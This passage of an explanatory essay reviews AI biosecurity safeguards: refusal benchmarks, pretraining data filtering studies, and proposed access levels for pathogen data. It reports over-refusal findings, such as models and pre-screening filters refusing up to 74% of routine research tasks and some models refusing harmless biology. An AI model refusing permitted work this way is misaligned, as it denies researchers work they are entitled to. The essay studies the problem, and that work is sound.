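NNSA supplied the criteria and also checked the test, so the 96.2% mainly measures agreement with the agency. Outsiders can't tell whether its criteria identify the questions that would bring somebody closer to a weapon. Relying on NNSA is still sensible, because it knows things about nuclear weapons that a private company can't, but the classifier would reproduce the agency's errors and the test would not reveal them.

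### What should a model refuse?

SecureBio's *BioTIER*, published in July 2026, tests whether models refuse what experts think they should. It sorts biology into three sets, each with its own rule on access.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance, a very small set of the most hazardous topics | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
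| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
| Related Biology, which is harmless but sometimes close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

*BioTIER* also recommends that developers remove the Catastrophe Avoidance material from training data. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and reviewers had to reach consensus on each prompt over three rounds.

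Consensus on a prompt is not a calibrated estimate of uplift. Three reviewers could agree that a question belongs in the strictest set even if one thinks an answer would double an attacker's chances and another thinks it would raise them by a tenth. Each prompt has a label for the asker's presumed skill but no stated baseline. *BioTIER* also describes the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line", but an access rule needs a line, and two prompts just either side of it may require opposite treatment despite differing very little in risk.

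SecureBio gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Three small language models then judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. The tested models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets. Most answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal rate on the restricted prompts, answered only 76.3%.

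Most of the wrongly refused prompts were close to the boundary between what should be answered and what should be refused. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* interprets these refusals as errors of judgement and suggests that defining the boundary better would reduce them. A better definition would not settle real disagreements about what is dangerous.

One theme, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Developers may have overlooked it, or their own experts may have considered it and judged it harmless. Refusal rates don't show which explanation is correct.

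The test in *BioTIER* records only whether a model gives a substantive answer. It counts an accurate, detailed answer the same as a slightly wrong one, although the two would help a user to very different degrees. *BioTIER* therefore presents its results as a measure of refusal policy and an upper limit on access to information, and leaves uplift to be measured in trials with people.

Refusals look much less accurate in a test with longer research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are invented scenarios with a concealed hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than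 red-team tasks.

The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, so systems that stopped more hazards also tended to stop more legitimate work. Most refusals came from filters that screen a request before the model starts on it. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react mainly to the wording of a request rather than the biology.

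SecureBio found that few models refuse much harmless biology, while Wintermute and colleagues found that many refuse routine research. Part of the difference comes from how the prompts are labelled. Many of SecureBio's harmless prompts are short and conceptual, whereas the routine research tasks are detailed and often dual-use. Some of those tasks might well belong in the set that SecureBio would reserve for verified scientists. SecureBio's test would then count refusing them to a member of the public as correct, while the other test would count it as an obstacle to research.

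Wintermute and colleagues accept this and don't prescribe a correct refusal rate. They point out that the routine methods have already passed peer review, so refusing them applies a stricter standard than journals do. But they also think a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should have different standards.

Labels can also come from official lists instead of a panel. *RefusalBench* (2026) draws its prompts from public databases and groups them in threes with the same task but different biological targets and regulatory risk classes. If a model refuses only one of the three, the wording of the task can't be the reason. Official classes are also more consistent than expert ratings often are. But a class describes the target, and the answer to a question about a high-risk target may be useless or widely known. *RefusalBench* treats it as an open question whether refusal filters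 prevent meaningful uplift or mainly hinder research.

None of these labels accounts for who is asking, although uplift depends on it. *Know your scientist* argues that restricting content is necessary but insufficient in biology, and that services should also verify users' identities, have research institutions vouch for them and watch for worrying patterns over time. SecureBio's middle set depends on a system like this. *BioTIER* warns that it would be hard to run, partly because verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their intent.

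### What should a model not learn?

A refusal leaves the knowledge in the model, so some researchers have tried removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from 24,453 papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had collected as proxies for hazardous knowledge. The papers cover related subjects but are meant to be harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from the papers. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. At that rate, a training set of 100 million documents would lose 8.4 million, or about 344 for every paper on the original list. A few badly chosen papers could therefore cause the filter to remove a lot of harmless text.

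A weaker version of the filter used a classifier to check the documents caught by the list in the final stage of training. The classifier had learned from papers and general biology texts labelled by experts, and from other texts labelled by a language model. It reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%, so it judged about 47% of the documents it checked to be acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

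Filtering worked well by O'Brien and colleagues' measures. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the WMDP test and showed no apparent overall loss in abilities outside biology. They also found that always picking the longest answer to the test's four-choice questions gives a score of 46%, so they set aside questions that other models could guess correctly from the answer choices alone.

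However, the papers that defined the filter and the questions that tested it came from the same benchmark. If the benchmark's makers misjudged which knowledge matters, the filter would remove the wrong documents and still pass the test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures factual knowledge related to biological risk rather than the ability to do harm. They also left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap with the targeted knowledge, so their results don't show how much a legitimate virologist would lose.

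Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how much the labels matter. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Language models, rather than experts, supplied the labels. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

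Removing tokens reduced medical ability more than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of biology ability. In the largest models, token removal lowered medical performance to what an unfiltered model could reach with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 for document removal. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, except for a slight loss in biology with token filtering.

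To see what bad labels would do, Rathi and Radford took a classifier that was right 89% of the time and flipped some of its decisions at random. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the share of decisions they flip, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The last term accounts for wrong decisions that become right when flipped. Flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, though further errors made less difference once the error rate was high.

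Rathi and Radford could partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its cut-off to filter out more material. A large enough model can still learn most of the useful material from what remains. This is encouraging for a developer whose experts disagree, but heavier filtering also reduced performance in all areas.

Randomly flipped labels resemble a tired labeller's slips more than a mistake shared by a whole panel. Another of their experiments comes closer to shared error, because it trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one, whose mistakes follow a pattern. The strong classifier did better than the weak one when the labels applied to tokens, but worse when they applied to whole documents. Experts normally rate whole documents, so a document classifier trained on their ratings may well reproduce their mistakes. But token classifiers trained on document labels were only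 slightly worse than those trained on token labels, so a developer could collect ratings of documents and still filter by token.

The choice of filter also affected later refusals. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Models filtered by token refused few ordinary questions.

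*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested filtering with labels that require hardly any judgement. The researchers used a public classification of organisms to identify viral proteins, removed larger or smaller groups of them from the training data, and trained models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text.

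They then tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196. In models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

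| Study | Source of the labels | Targeted ability | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Papers collected by a benchmark's makers | No better than chance on one form of the test | No apparent overall loss outside biology |
| Rathi and Radford | Language models | Close to chance on medical exams | Slight loss in biology with token filtering |
| Maiwald and colleagues | A public classification of organisms | 36% of the improvement from larger models | 99% of the improvement |

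These results show that filtering can be selective when the labels match the ability that researchers want to remove, but not that the labels match how dangerous the data is. Maiwald and colleagues write that they measured ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for such models. Under their labels, any loss of performance on viral proteins also counts as a success, although vaccine researchers need those predictions.

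A broader label also did not increase the effect in proportion to the number of proteins removed. In models of one size, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins. A developer that wanted to limit the disadvantage to researchers could therefore get more than half of this effect with a much narrower filter.

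### Controls on the data itself

Filtering by one developer doesn't stop another from using the same data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost all other data open. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, is less worried about standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude than about specialised models for biological research, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

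*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, based on how much the data is expected to help an AI model gain worrying abilities. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At higher levels, users would have to prove their identity and then get approval for each use. At the top two levels, they would work inside a secure system that lets them analyse the data without removing it.

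The rules would apply only to new data. The lead researcher would assign the data a level before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Researchers and committees could appeal to an independent body, a right that few of the other procedures for rating knowledge give the people affected.

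Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement. They criticise existing American policy for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They describe the levels as preliminary and expect the board to replace them with precise lists. Until it does, two researchers with similar data could easily choose different levels.

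The levels also assume that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain the related ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make good predictions from simpler data, and that the framework would need revision if this proves common. The protein experiments give the assumption some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those groups, which suggests that they did not easily fill the gap from other data.

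*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the practical objection that much of the early research on how the virus behaves might have fallen under the restricted levels. Scientists shared the first genome sequence openly on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers were using early data to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

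Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but somebody must first decide that an outbreak is happening. In January 2020, a panel would have had to judge a new virus before anybody knew how far it would spread, and perhaps before the panel had ever met. Approved researchers could still have used restricted data, so the likely harm is delay rather than a complete loss of access, but even short delays matter at that stage. Lifting restrictions automatically, for example when health authorities report an unexplained cluster of cases, would solve much of this problem, but it would also open the data before anybody knows how dangerous they are.

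### Too much or too little

The cut-off determines which kind of error is more common. Suppose one cut-off catches 95 of 100 dangerous pages and removes 10,000 harmless ones, while a lower one catches 99 and removes 50,000. The lower cut-off removes 10,000 more harmless pages for each extra dangerous page it catches, so it is worth using only if missing a dangerous page does more than 10,000 times as much harm as losing a harmless one.

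Researchers often choose a cut-off without any such comparison. For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford used the one that gave the highest F1 score, a standard measure of a classifier's performance:

F1 = 2 × correct removals ÷ (2 × correct removals + wrong removals + misses)

A wrong removal and a miss lower this score equally. That is reasonable for an experiment on medicine, but a developer that used the same rule for weapons would treat the two errors as equally serious.

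How costly an error is also depends on whether anyone can correct it.

| Decision | If it restricts too much | If it restricts too little |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | The developer can change the rule and the user can ask again | The developer can refuse the next request but can't take back the answer |
| Removing training data | The developer can train the model further on the missing material | The developer can add refusals, if it still controls the model |
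| Restricting access to new data | The authorities can lift the restriction, but lost time is gone | Nobody can recall copies already made |

Refusals are the easiest to change. In SecureBio's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, and it still answered almost all the harmless ones. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over a similar period. Neither change required new expert labels. Users also know when they have been refused and can complain, which gives the developer some evidence of its mistakes.

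The effects of filtering are harder to notice. The small filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained sometimes gave fluent but false medical answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A scientist who gets such an answer may not realise that the model never saw the relevant papers. Rathi and Radford found that a developer that discovers it removed too much can put the material back without retraining the model from scratch, though this still takes more work than changing a refusal rule.

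The effects of even thorough filtering may not last if anyone can download the model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

A second check reduces the harm done by flagging too much. Anthropic screens every exchange with a chatbot using a classifier that needs little compute, and passes the flagged ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them at once. The first classifier can then raise many false alarms without users noticing. In the washing machine example, suppose that a second check clears 90% of the harmless pages that the classifier flagged and leaves 98% of the dangerous ones flagged. The company would then remove 1,187 harmless pages instead of 11,870, and 839 dangerous pages instead of 856. But the check can't recover the 144 dangerous pages that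 the first classifier missed, which include nearly all the pages about plugs.

Developers can also restore filtered knowledge for only some users. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use information provided in its prompt. They suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of dual-use knowledge that only trusted users can access. If experts later changed their minds about a document, the company could add or remove it without retraining the model.
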